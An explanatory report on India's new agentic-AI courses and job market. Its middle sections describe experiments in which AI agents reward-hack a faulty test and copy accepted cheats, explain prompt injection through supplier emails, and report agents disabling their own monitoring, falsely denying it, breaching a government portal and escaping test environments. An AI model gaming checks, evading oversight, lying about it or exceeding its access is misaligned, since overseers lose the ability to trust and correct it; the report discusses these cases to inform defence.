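Teams also have advantages. The sepsis study builds on a paper by Shen and colleagues (2026) titled *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*. A company can reasonably use a team that does better work but is worse at noticing harm, provided that a person or a designated agent checks the final result. The announced topic of orchestration could include such checks, or it could cover only how to pass work from one agent to the next.

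### A cheat that other agents copy

Agents can also pass a check without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. Suppose the invoice system accepts any payment whose total matches the order. An agent with access to the order records could pass this check by changing the price of each chair from ₹4,500 to ₹4,800.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) used 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to study how reward hacking spreads. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests was faulty, so correct code would fail it. An honest agent could submit the correct code anyway or report the fault. Some agents instead wrote code just to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

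When agents running on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna model worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, before the record held anything to copy. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions, which told agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of 68 single agents given this sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who worked without it.

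The sentence was true and sounds harmless. People who write instructions for office agents will often include something similar, such as "payments with matching totals go straight to the manager".

Seeing another agent cheat successfully had an even larger effect. The table shows the share of agents running on three OpenAI models that cheated, by the number of accepted cheats in the record.

| Model | None | One | Three |
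| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. The choice of model can evidently matter more than anything the user does, but models may rank differently in other settings. Vaid cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

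#### Why catching the cheat was not enough

In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the submitted code and approved only one of 172 cheats. But the rejected cheats stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated. The record may have given these agents a method they would not otherwise have tried. If a company's checker catches a falsified order, the company should therefore reverse the payment and also remove the order from the records other agents can read.

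Early warnings reduced cheating. When the record showed an unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated. The number fell to 12 after an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, and to two after a second warning. Once the record had labelled the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. The best time for a supervisor to step in is before the faulty check has approved anything.

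Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents each, in which every agent could see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When the agents moved to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rule.

This last result is encouraging, but cheating did carry over in a smaller experiment. When the same agents went on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, 39% cheated, little more than the 32%. Starting a new conversation for each batch of invoices takes almost no effort and may prevent some cheating from carrying over.

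All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and the researcher planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The results show how easily cheating can spread, but not how often it starts in an office. Learners can apply this by looking for ways to cheat their own checks before an agent finds them. A teacher could set this as an afternoon exercise, even on a no-code platform.

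### How outside text can mislead an agent

An ordinary payment program reads an account number into a field and can only use it as an account number. A language model receives the company's instructions, the supplier's email and the results from its tools all as text. Developers mark the source of each piece of text and train models to give priority to the company's instructions. But this priority is a learned tendency that the software doesn't enforce, so the model can follow a sentence in an email as if it were an order. A deliberate attempt to make this happen is called prompt injection.

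The agent needs to act on some of what emails say, so telling it to ignore everything in them would not solve the problem. It should adjust the payment if an email says "We delivered only 38 chairs", but it should make further checks before acting on "Our bank account has changed". These messages differ in their consequences and in how anyone could confirm them, and a model may misjudge both.

Vaid's experiments suggest a related weakness that can arise without an attacker. Agents that wrote down their reasoning often said they were copying an earlier cheat because it had been accepted, although their instructions forbade cheating. They treated a description of what had happened as a kind of permission, and an old email in which a manager once approved a payment without an order could have the same effect.

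Limiting an agent's permissions reduces what it can do if someone fools it, though it doesn't make the agent harder to fool. For example, an invoice agent might be allowed to draft payments only to accounts in the company's supplier records. Limits can also prevent leaks. An agent that reads emails from strangers, can open the salary file and can send messages outside the company could be tricked into leaking the salaries. Removing any one of these abilities prevents this kind of leak, and most invoice agents don't need the salary file.

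Human approval can stop a bad payment that the agent's permissions allow, provided the approver doesn't rely only on the text that misled the agent. For example, the approver could call the supplier on a number from the company's own files. A manager asked to approve every mailbox search may stop paying attention, as people do after too many false alarms, so it is better to require approval only before actions that cost money or are difficult to reverse.

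Learners could practise all of this without writing code. The engineering course includes "tool integration", which is how outside text reaches an agent, and the introductory course could cover permissions when it teaches "governing" workflows. But neither course's announced contents mention security, and a learner who connects an agent to a real mailbox in the first lesson faces security risks immediately.

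### Incidents outside the laboratory

According to EconoTimes, OpenAI reported on 20 October 2026 that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring, and that one then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

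Something similar could happen in an accounts department if a clerk asked an agent to clear a backlog of held invoices and the agent switched off the rule that holds them. Given the false denial at OpenAI, both the rule and the log of what happened have to be outside the agent's control. The engineering course could cover this under deployment.

Another OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, in June. The Australian government didn't find out until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". Anyone who runs an agent needs to know whom to tell, and how soon, when it accesses a system it shouldn't, and an introductory course could cover this in ten minutes.

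In November, California sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which, according to the state's attorney general, agents escaped from testing environments. The state wants a court to order safeguards. These cases show that a company full of experts can miss what its agents are doing. They are weak evidence of how often office agents will cause harm, because OpenAI's agents are far more powerful than a no-code agent with access to one mailbox and a spreadsheet.

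Scientists who use agents want to be able to trace what the agents did. In November, the research institute Ai2 published interviews with 17 such scientists in *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*. Someone who delegates a data analysis needs to know which methods the agent used, which files it accessed and whether the results are reproducible, according to Ai2. A payment log should provide similar information.

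### Who is accountable in India

Participants in MeitY's February 2026 roundtable raised the question of accountability but did not settle it. They came from technology companies, policy and law. There were two panels, one on business and industry and one on policy. Digital India's one-paragraph *Trust, Safety and Governance Take Centre Stage at Agentic AI Roundtable* (2026) does not mention who should pay if an agent sends ₹192,000 to a fraudster: the company, the maker of the model, the no-code platform or the clerk who set up the agent.

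In October, the Data Security Council of India, an industry body for data protection, published a guide to how existing legal doctrines apply when agents from several suppliers work together and something goes wrong (Rediff, *DSCI Releases India-Focused AI Liability Guide For Agentic AI*, 2026). The guide is a discussion paper open to comments from industry, so companies can use it to prepare contracts but can't rely on it as law.

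The summer's incidents renewed a debate over whether India needs binding oversight and independent testing of the most advanced systems, according to Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026). In *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire*, Ravindran and Joshi (2026) argue for independent checks and tiered rules on access. Most such rules would apply to the developers of powerful models, so a small business owner would still have to decide who approves payments. A course on "governing" agents could have learners write that decision down on one page.

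### How long the skills will last

Specific tools for building agents become outdated quickly. In August 2025, OpenAI announced that it would shut down its Assistants API, a service for building agents, in August 2026, less than three years after launching it. In October 2025, Microsoft announced a new Agent Framework to succeed its earlier tools AutoGen and Semantic Kernel. That same month, LangChain, one of the frameworks in NIELIT's online internship, released version 1.0 and moved many of its older functions into a separate package. Someone who learned any of these tools in 2024 would have had to relearn part of the work within about two years.

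AI models are also doing more of the building themselves. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to a company assessment reported by The Rundown AI. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad request, under human supervision, and the figure relies partly on Claude's own ratings. If a model can build research software this way, it can probably connect an invoice reader to a spreadsheet. A learner who spends ten hours arranging blocks on a screen may soon be able to get the same workflow by describing it in two sentences.

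Agents may automate repetitive coding and operations, but people will still have to define goals, ask better questions and interpret results, according to Hindustan Times' *From Writing Code to Supervising AI* (2026). In an example from Anthropic, Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken data pipeline, then left an engineer with one important decision, whether to put the repair into use.

The experiments on teams partly support this second view. On the sepsis task, the gap between teams and single agents was largest for the most capable model, but it should have shrunk as models improved if better models made supervision unnecessary. However, Claude Opus 5.5 followed the rules in all of Vaid's tests, so a new model can also remove a problem that users of other models still have to watch for. Models can also do much of the governing, as in the sepsis study, where a manager agent wrote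 the safety specification and chose the safety lead after people told it to.

Even OpenAI's researchers are unsure what work will be left for people. They credited people with the sampled ideas behind the GPT-6 Astra model, but said the company's coding agent helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge over AI in coming up with ideas.

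People will likely keep choosing goals for longer than they keep devising methods, because goals depend on what people want and who bears the cost. A hospital, for example, has to decide whether to pay to catch another sepsis case, and answer for the patients it misses, even if a model can calculate the cost. People will likely also keep setting agents' permissions as long as the law holds a company responsible for its payments. This work may need fewer people than building agents did, since one OpenAI researcher already supervises the equivalent of nearly six agents working full-time.

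The ability to test an agent probably falls somewhere in between. Models can already write test cases, and they will get better at it, but someone at the company still has to know that one supplier sends blurred photographs and another puts the delivery charge in a footnote. A clerk with ten years in accounts may know more of this than a new engineering graduate, which is a good argument for a course that really is for everyone.

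Tools are soon replaced, so the engineering course could have students build the invoice agent twice, with two different frameworks, and test both versions on the same hundred invoices. They would forget many of the commands within a year, but whatever tool their employer has, they could still use the invoices, the expected answers and their experience of finding out which version was wrong.

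## What job-market data and employer surveys show in India

People who finish the new courses will need employers willing to pay for their skills. Krishnan, the senior official at MeitY, predicted that India would employ large numbers of people to deploy AI. IT services companies are a good place to check that prediction because they install and run technology for other businesses and hire tens of thousands of new graduates.

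### Hiring at the large IT companies

India's five largest IT services companies added 16,055 employees between April and September 2026, compared with 3,097 in the same months of 2025, according to Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026). The 2025 figure was unusually low, mainly because Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), the largest of the five, had decided to lay off nearly 20,000 people. The latest increase is roughly 1% of the companies' combined workforce of well over a million.

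One quarter of strong hiring can give a misleading picture of job growth. Infosys added 4,480 employees between July and September but employed only 551 more people than a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Infosys Adds 4,480 Employees as IT Services Attrition Falls to 12.7%* (2026). HCLTech added 6,450 employees after its headcount fell by 3,292 in the previous quarter, according to Prokerala's *HCLTech adds 6,450 employees in Q2, highest quarterly hiring in 16 quarters* (2026).

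Much of the intake consisted of freshers, the Indian term for graduates without work experience. TCS took on 10,000, according to *TCS adds 4,458 employees in Q2, on boards 10,000 freshers* (Dhruvaraj, 2026). Over the half-year, Infosys took on 8,000, HCLTech about 7,200 and Wipro 1,000. These four companies took on more than 26,000 freshers in total, but the combined headcount of all five grew by only 16,055, so the rest of their workforce must have shrunk by about 10,000 or more. The research firm UnearthInsight counts only 12,000 to 13,000 freshers at the five companies, which is hard to reconcile with the companies' own numbers.

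Neeti Sharma, who runs the staffing company TeamLease Digital, told Business Standard that companies were laying off more people than they replaced, particularly staff with 5 to 12 years' experience in application maintenance, manual testing, infrastructure support and basic technical support. She said AI was reducing the need for routine work in these roles. Hiring for AI, cloud computing, cybersecurity and specialised engineering was growing by about 16% a year, even though overall IT hiring had fallen by 3%.

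The companies' statements point to both a need for skills and slow growth. TCS's chief financial officer said it had hired more subcontractors to meet near-term needs for skills and delivery, although tougher US visa rules also pushed companies towards subcontracting. TCS put its AI revenue at $3.1 billion a year, but its total revenue grew by only 0.5% in the quarter, according to EconoTimes' *HCLTech Leads Four Major Indian IT Firms in Q2 Revenue Growth* (2026). Dhruvaraj (2026) reported in *India's IT firms hold margins as AI gains offset cost pressures* that AI-led productivity measures helped the companies protect their profit margins.

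Business Standard's *India's IT companies likely to see sombre H1 FY27 as weakness persists* (2026) attributes the slow growth to economic uncertainty and geopolitical volatility as well as AI. AI contributes because clients who know that it speeds up the work expect to pay less. A course can do little about any of these causes.

### The official scenarios

The main official argument for AI training comes from *Roadmap for Job Creation in the AI Economy* (2025), a report by NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank. The report estimates how many people would work in technology and customer service by 2031, with and without a strong national response to AI.

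| Workforce | 2023 | 2031, weak response | 2031, strong response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technology | 7.5–8 million | 6 million | 10 million |
| Customer service | 2–2.5 million | 1.8 million | 3.1 million |

The main text gives a possible gain of 2 million jobs in technology, but in one of the forewords Debjani Ghosh, the former head of Intel's South Asian business, promises "up to 4 million new opportunities". The larger number is probably the gap between the two scenarios, not growth from today.

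NITI Aayog worked with BCG and NASSCOM, both of which stand to gain from a large national effort. BCG advises companies on AI, and NASSCOM helps run the FutureSkills Prime training platform.

The technology scenarios depend on two assumptions. The IT services industry grows by 3–9% a year, and the price that clients pay per full-time worker rises by 5–8% a year. The number of workers can increase only if revenue grows faster than revenue per worker. The most and least favourable combinations are

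1.09 / 1.05 ≈ 1.038 and 1.03 / 1.08 ≈ 0.954,

or growth of 3.8% a year and a decline of 4.6%. Over the eight years from 2023, the workforce would go from about 7.75 million to either 10.5 million or 5.3 million, a slightly wider range than NITI Aayog's.

Training can affect both assumptions, with opposite effects on jobs. Skilled workers may help a company win more business, but they also let it do the same business with fewer people. If revenue grew by 9% a year and revenue per worker by 8%, there would be only about 8.3 million jobs in 2031. A successful training programme could therefore increase the industry's revenue without adding many jobs.

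NITI Aayog's *India's Technology Services* (February 2026) puts the industry's recent growth at 4–5% a year. With 4.5% growth, NITI Aayog's 2025 assumptions imply 6 to 7.5 million technology jobs in 2031. The lower end matches the pessimistic scenario, and even the upper end would mean no growth since 2023. However, revenue per worker doesn't yet seem to be rising as fast as NITI Aayog assumed. UnearthInsight's founder, Gaurav Vasu, told Business Standard that headcount was still growing largely in line with revenue. If that continues, employment will grow slowly rather than fall, but AI agents may well stop headcount from keeping pace with revenue.

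The 2026 document's main target is annual revenue of $750–850 billion by 2035, up from about $265 billion. On current trends, NITI Aayog expects $500–580 billion. Companies could reach this target by selling software and AI agents that need few staff, so the NITI Aayog chief executive's description of the challenge as "not one of displacement, but of transition" is hopeful.

#### The proposed remedies

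In both documents, NITI Aayog proposes a national AI talent mission. In 2025, it wanted the mission to add AI to school and university courses, attract researchers from abroad, and retrain the current workforce. It also called for shared open data and computing power. It complained that ministries were running many uncoordinated programmes. A new pair of courses from one ministry's institute could easily become another such programme.

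For people already in the industry, the 2025 roadmap recommends flexible master's and doctoral programmes in AI. These differ greatly from a short course on building agents, although NITI Aayog also approves of basic AI literacy programmes through schemes such as PMKVY. It acknowledges that a programme can enrol many students but see few finish, as happened with the 1.86 million undergraduates who enrolled in virtual internships run with Microsoft.

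Some of the roadmap's technical estimates are out of date. BCG studied more than 35 pilot projects and found that generative AI made software development 10–20% more productive overall, and up to 50–60% for simple applications. The estimated gain for infrastructure and network operations was less than 10%, so NITI Aayog expected AI to disrupt them less. A year later, Sharma listed infrastructure support among the shrinking roles. The two categories may not match exactly, but this is still a reason not to design a long course around a forecast of which technical jobs are safe.

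### What speakers said at the AI summit

At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, India's chief economic adviser, V. Anantha Nageswaran, said that only a small share of the millions of people entering the labour market each year had received formal training. He argued that AI would support mass employment only with political will and a capable state, according to ThePrint's *It's skill or sink, say panellists at AI Impact Summit* (2026). The government had by then proposed a committee to assess AI's effect on jobs, but it was already expanding AI training without that assessment.

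Sanjeev Bikhchandani, the founder of Info Edge, which owns the job site Naukri, advised young people to learn practical AI tools. He said companies were mostly using AI to become more efficient and reach new markets, not to replace employees. Vineet Nayar, a former head of HCL Technologies, expected some repetitive IT roles to shrink and start-ups to create new jobs.

Bikhchandani's advice supports a course on using agents, but Nayar's argument is less favourable to a course on building them. Digital Terminal's *Future of Employability in AI Era Takes Center Stage* (2026) reports him saying that AI was automating narrow skills and that people would need imagination and the ability to think about whole systems. Other speakers warned that narrow technical training was losing its relevance, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India AI Summit Flags Urgent Reset in Skills Model*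 (2026). That warning applies to a course that teaches commands in one framework, but mostly not to one that teaches people to decide which invoices an agent should handle and to test whether it handles them correctly.

NeGD's *Labour Market Resilience in Focus* (2026) reports that participants at another session discussed early international signs of pressure on younger workers in jobs where AI can do much of the work. The speakers offered opinions and international comparisons but little Indian data, so the summit is better evidence of what officials and employers believe than of what is happening to jobs.

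### What job advertisements measure

By January 2026, 14% of Indian job postings mentioned AI, up from 8.9% a year earlier, according to a report by NASSCOM and the job site Indeed, covered in CIO&Leader's *AI hiring is surging across India, but a skills crisis is emerging*. Only 1.5% of Indian postings mentioned generative AI in late 2025, according to Outlook Business' *AI-based Jobs Rise Across Sectors, 71% of White-Collar Employees Using AI*. Some employers who want people to build agents will use terms other than "generative AI", but most of the postings in the 14% probably concern AI more generally.

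A larger share of job postings mentioning AI doesn't necessarily mean more jobs. Data and analytics has the highest share, at 39% (Indeed Hiring Lab, 2025), but postings in that field were down 14% in July 2026. If 100 postings fell to 86 while the share mentioning AI rose from 39% to 42%, the number mentioning AI would still drop from 39 to 36.

Data from job sites also conflict on whether technology hiring is growing. The July figures come from Free Press Journal's *India’s Hiring Demand Rebounds In July After Three-Month Slide*, and the November figure comes from Business Today's *Banking jobs jump 52%, software jobs fall 12%* (2026). foundit's *India’s Hiring Landscape in April 2026* (2026) reports a boom on the company's own tracker. Makhana Mornings' *Naukri’s October hiring index rises 14%, with uneven sector growth* (2026) gives Naukri's figures and explains the method.

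| Job site | Date | Category | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| foundit | April 2026 | IT roles in all industries | Up 55% |
| Indeed | July 2026 | Software development | Down 18% |
| Indeed | July 2026 | IT infrastructure, operations and support | Down 24% |
| Naukri | October 2026 | IT software and services companies | Up 5% |
| Indeed | November 2026 | Software | Down 12% |

The figures differ partly because foundit counts IT roles, while Naukri counts hiring by IT companies. A bank's advertisement for a programmer therefore adds only to foundit's IT figure. Naukri also includes recruiters' searches of its CV database and excludes campus placements, through which IT companies hire many graduates. Even so, a rise of 55% and falls of 12–18% are too far apart for either result alone to represent the state of the market.

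Employers posted 290,256 AI-linked roles in India in 2025, according to foundit, which projected 32% growth to nearly 380,000 in 2026. NewKerala's *AI Hiring Boom* reported in its headline that India would "add" 380,000 AI jobs, but the projection is for job postings. Many postings are for replacements for people who have left, and others never lead to a hire.

The increase most relevant to these courses is in advertisements for forward deployed engineers, who work closely with customers to fit technology to their business. The advertisements grew nearly 19-fold between June 2025 and June 2026, according to IANS's *India's 'Forward Deployed Engineer' job postings surge 19-fold* (2026). This is the sort of work that Krishnan had in mind. But a 19-fold rise could still mean few jobs for 100,000 trainees, for example if advertisements rose from 50 to 950. Employers are also likely to want experience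 for a job that involves going into another company and changing how it works.

Course sellers have a reason to emphasise the most hopeful numbers. *Agentic AI Jobs in 2026* (Singh, 2026), published on an IIT Kharagpur online course site, describes strong demand for people who can use agent frameworks. It includes AutoGen among these frameworks, although Microsoft had already announced AutoGen's successor.

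### Certificates and pay

The NASSCOM–Indeed report found that about 40% of employers put demonstrable AI skills and certifications above formal degrees, and another 32% value both equally. These figures may overstate the value of a course certificate because they group certifications with skills, which employers may value differently. For example, an employer who asks an applicant to repair a faulty invoice agent is looking for skill and may not care about the certificate. The figures also fit poorly with the auditors' finding that certificates from NASSCOM's own platform lacked industry recognition.

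Another NASSCOM–Indeed poll surveyed more than 120 heads of human resources at technology companies. About 45% said AI handled over 40% of their company's software development, according to Free Press Journal's *97% Of Indian Tech HR Leaders Predict Human-AI Collaboration By 2027* (2026). These figures are managers' estimates, not measurements of code, and the sample excludes the small businesses and ordinary offices that might employ graduates of the introductory course.

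A NASSCOM study from July 2026 is more useful for deciding what to teach. It rated nearly 70% of technology workers with up to three years' experience as proficient in AI, according to SAPinsider. The clearest gaps were in engineering judgment, AI orchestration and technical depth. The engineering course lists orchestration as a topic, so NIELIT and Intel have identified a real weakness if the study is right. Engineering judgment and technical depth usually take longer to develop. The high proficiency rate also means that basic familiarity with AI is too common among early-career technology workers to set an applicant apart.

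Independent wage data are available for occupations, but not for skills as specific as building agents. *India's Jobs in Transition* (Ahmed, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) used seven rounds of the government's labour force survey, covering 2018 to 2025. Median wages for professionals rose by 22.6% after inflation, while wages for technicians and associate professionals, who rank just below them, fell by about 20%. The extra pay for more education also declined.

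The Ashoka University researchers suggest that workers' skills may not match what employers need. The fall in technicians' pay could also mean that too many people were competing for these jobs. A well-chosen course should raise pay if the problem is a skills mismatch, but it could push pay down further by adding applicants if there were already too many. The survey records people's occupations but not whether they can build or supervise an agent, so it can't show which explanation is right.

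### Too few skills, too few jobs, or different tasks

India's job market could be short of skills, short of jobs, or changing in ways that reward people who already know the work. Each possibility leads to a different prediction about the courses.

| Explanation | What should happen to people who take a course |
| --- | --- |
| Too few skilled people | They fill vacancies and earn more than similar applicants |
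| Too few jobs | They mostly take jobs that other applicants would have got |
| A shift in tasks | They benefit mainly if they already have relevant experience |

The evidence for a skills shortage is strongest in specialised work. Companies are hiring more people for AI and cybersecurity while hiring fewer overall, and TCS is paying subcontractors partly for their skills. NASSCOM, which NITI Aayog cites, estimated that India had only half the AI talent it needed. But a shortage of experienced AI engineers doesn't mean that employers need more people with an introductory certificate. The engineering course could help experienced programmers move into this work, but would probably do much less for a graduate who has never maintained a system that people depend on.

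The shortage of jobs is more visible in medium-skill work. Ahmed and colleagues found that between 2018 and 2025, employment grew mostly in low-skill work and to a lesser extent in some professions, while medium-skill occupations hardly grew. *AI won't create India's jobs crisis, but it could deepen it* (Mahajan, Sharma and Wadhwa, August 2026) identifies fewer middle-skill opportunities as a difficulty for educated young people. Many people hope a certificate will lead to a job of this kind. Competition among many trainees for the same few openings may also help explain why randomised trials of job training find modest average effects.

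A shift in tasks would probably help experienced staff and hurt beginners, because an agent can do a junior's routine work but someone still has to judge the result. A few American employers have reported something similar, telling the Federal Reserve that AI had replaced entry-level positions or made existing staff productive enough to reduce hiring, according to S&P Global (2025).

The Indian pattern is different so far. IANS's *India's white-collar hiring up 14 pc in Oct on manufacturing push* (2026) reports that Naukri's hiring measure rose in October 2026 by 22% for people with more than 13 years' experience and by 15% for freshers, but by only 11% for those with four to seven years. The timing of Diwali inflated all of these figures, but it did not obviously inflate the differences between them. Together with the fall in non-fresher staff at the IT companies, these differences suggest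 that mid-career workers in routine roles are in the most trouble. A manual tester with eight years' experience, for example, is too expensive for a junior job and may not have the skills for a senior one.

That tester is perhaps the best candidate for the engineering course, because years of finding faults in software are good preparation for finding faults in an agent. Teaching an experienced tester to use agent tools is much easier than giving a fresher eight years of practice. An accounts clerk could benefit from the introductory course for the same reason. NIELIT could do more good by recruiting through employers that are cutting routine roles than by advertising to students who want a first job.

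### Who can take part

Few Indian workers are employed in technology services. Ahmed and colleagues' figures imply that about 490 million people aged 15 to 59 were working in 2025, so 8 million technology workers would be less than 2% of them. NITI Aayog writes that technology services employ 13% of the country's workforce, which can't be right. Only 6.7% of the working-age population had high-skill jobs outside farming. NITI Aayog also notes that about 400 million people in the informal sector have little access to formal training.

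India's largest recent gains in wage employment were in jobs done without a computer. The country added 14.8 million mining and construction labourers between 2018 and 2025, compared with 2.4 million software, database and network professionals. Few of those labourers would have an immediate use for an AI agent, whereas number-handling clerks are in one of the occupations that AI could affect most. The most exposed occupations as a group were still adding jobs when the survey data ended in 2025, but agents have improved considerably since then.

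Job advertisements don't cover self-employed people, a large potential audience who make up 35.5% of workers outside farming. A shopkeeper who saves an hour a day on supplier emails could gain from "Agentic AI for Everyone", but this would not be recorded as a job placement. People who work alone outside farming earn an average of ₹427 a day after adjusting for inflation. IIT Kanpur's course of the same name, at ₹7,080, would cost them two to three weeks' earnings, before any charge for using an AI model. If a course were free, a shopkeeper would still lose a day's income for each day away from the shop.

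Language could exclude as many people as price. MeitY already offers its free introductory course, YUVA AI For All, in 11 Indian languages, including Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Telugu, according to the Press Information Bureau's *India's Youth Dividend in the AI Era* (2026). The new courses could also be translated, but translating the lectures would not be enough if the no-code platform's menus and error messages were only in English. A learner can ask a model to translate an error message, but this is awkward for someone still learning what the menus mean.

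Access to a computer is a harder problem. People can watch lessons on a phone, but arranging and testing a workflow on a small screen is slow, and a weak connection can interrupt a test. NIELIT has helped set up 27 data and AI labs in smaller cities, and the government has approved 174 more in industrial training institutes and polytechnics. If NIELIT opened these labs in the evenings, with a teacher who speaks the local language, the introductory course could reach shopkeepers and clerks who don't have a laptop and can't attend during the day.
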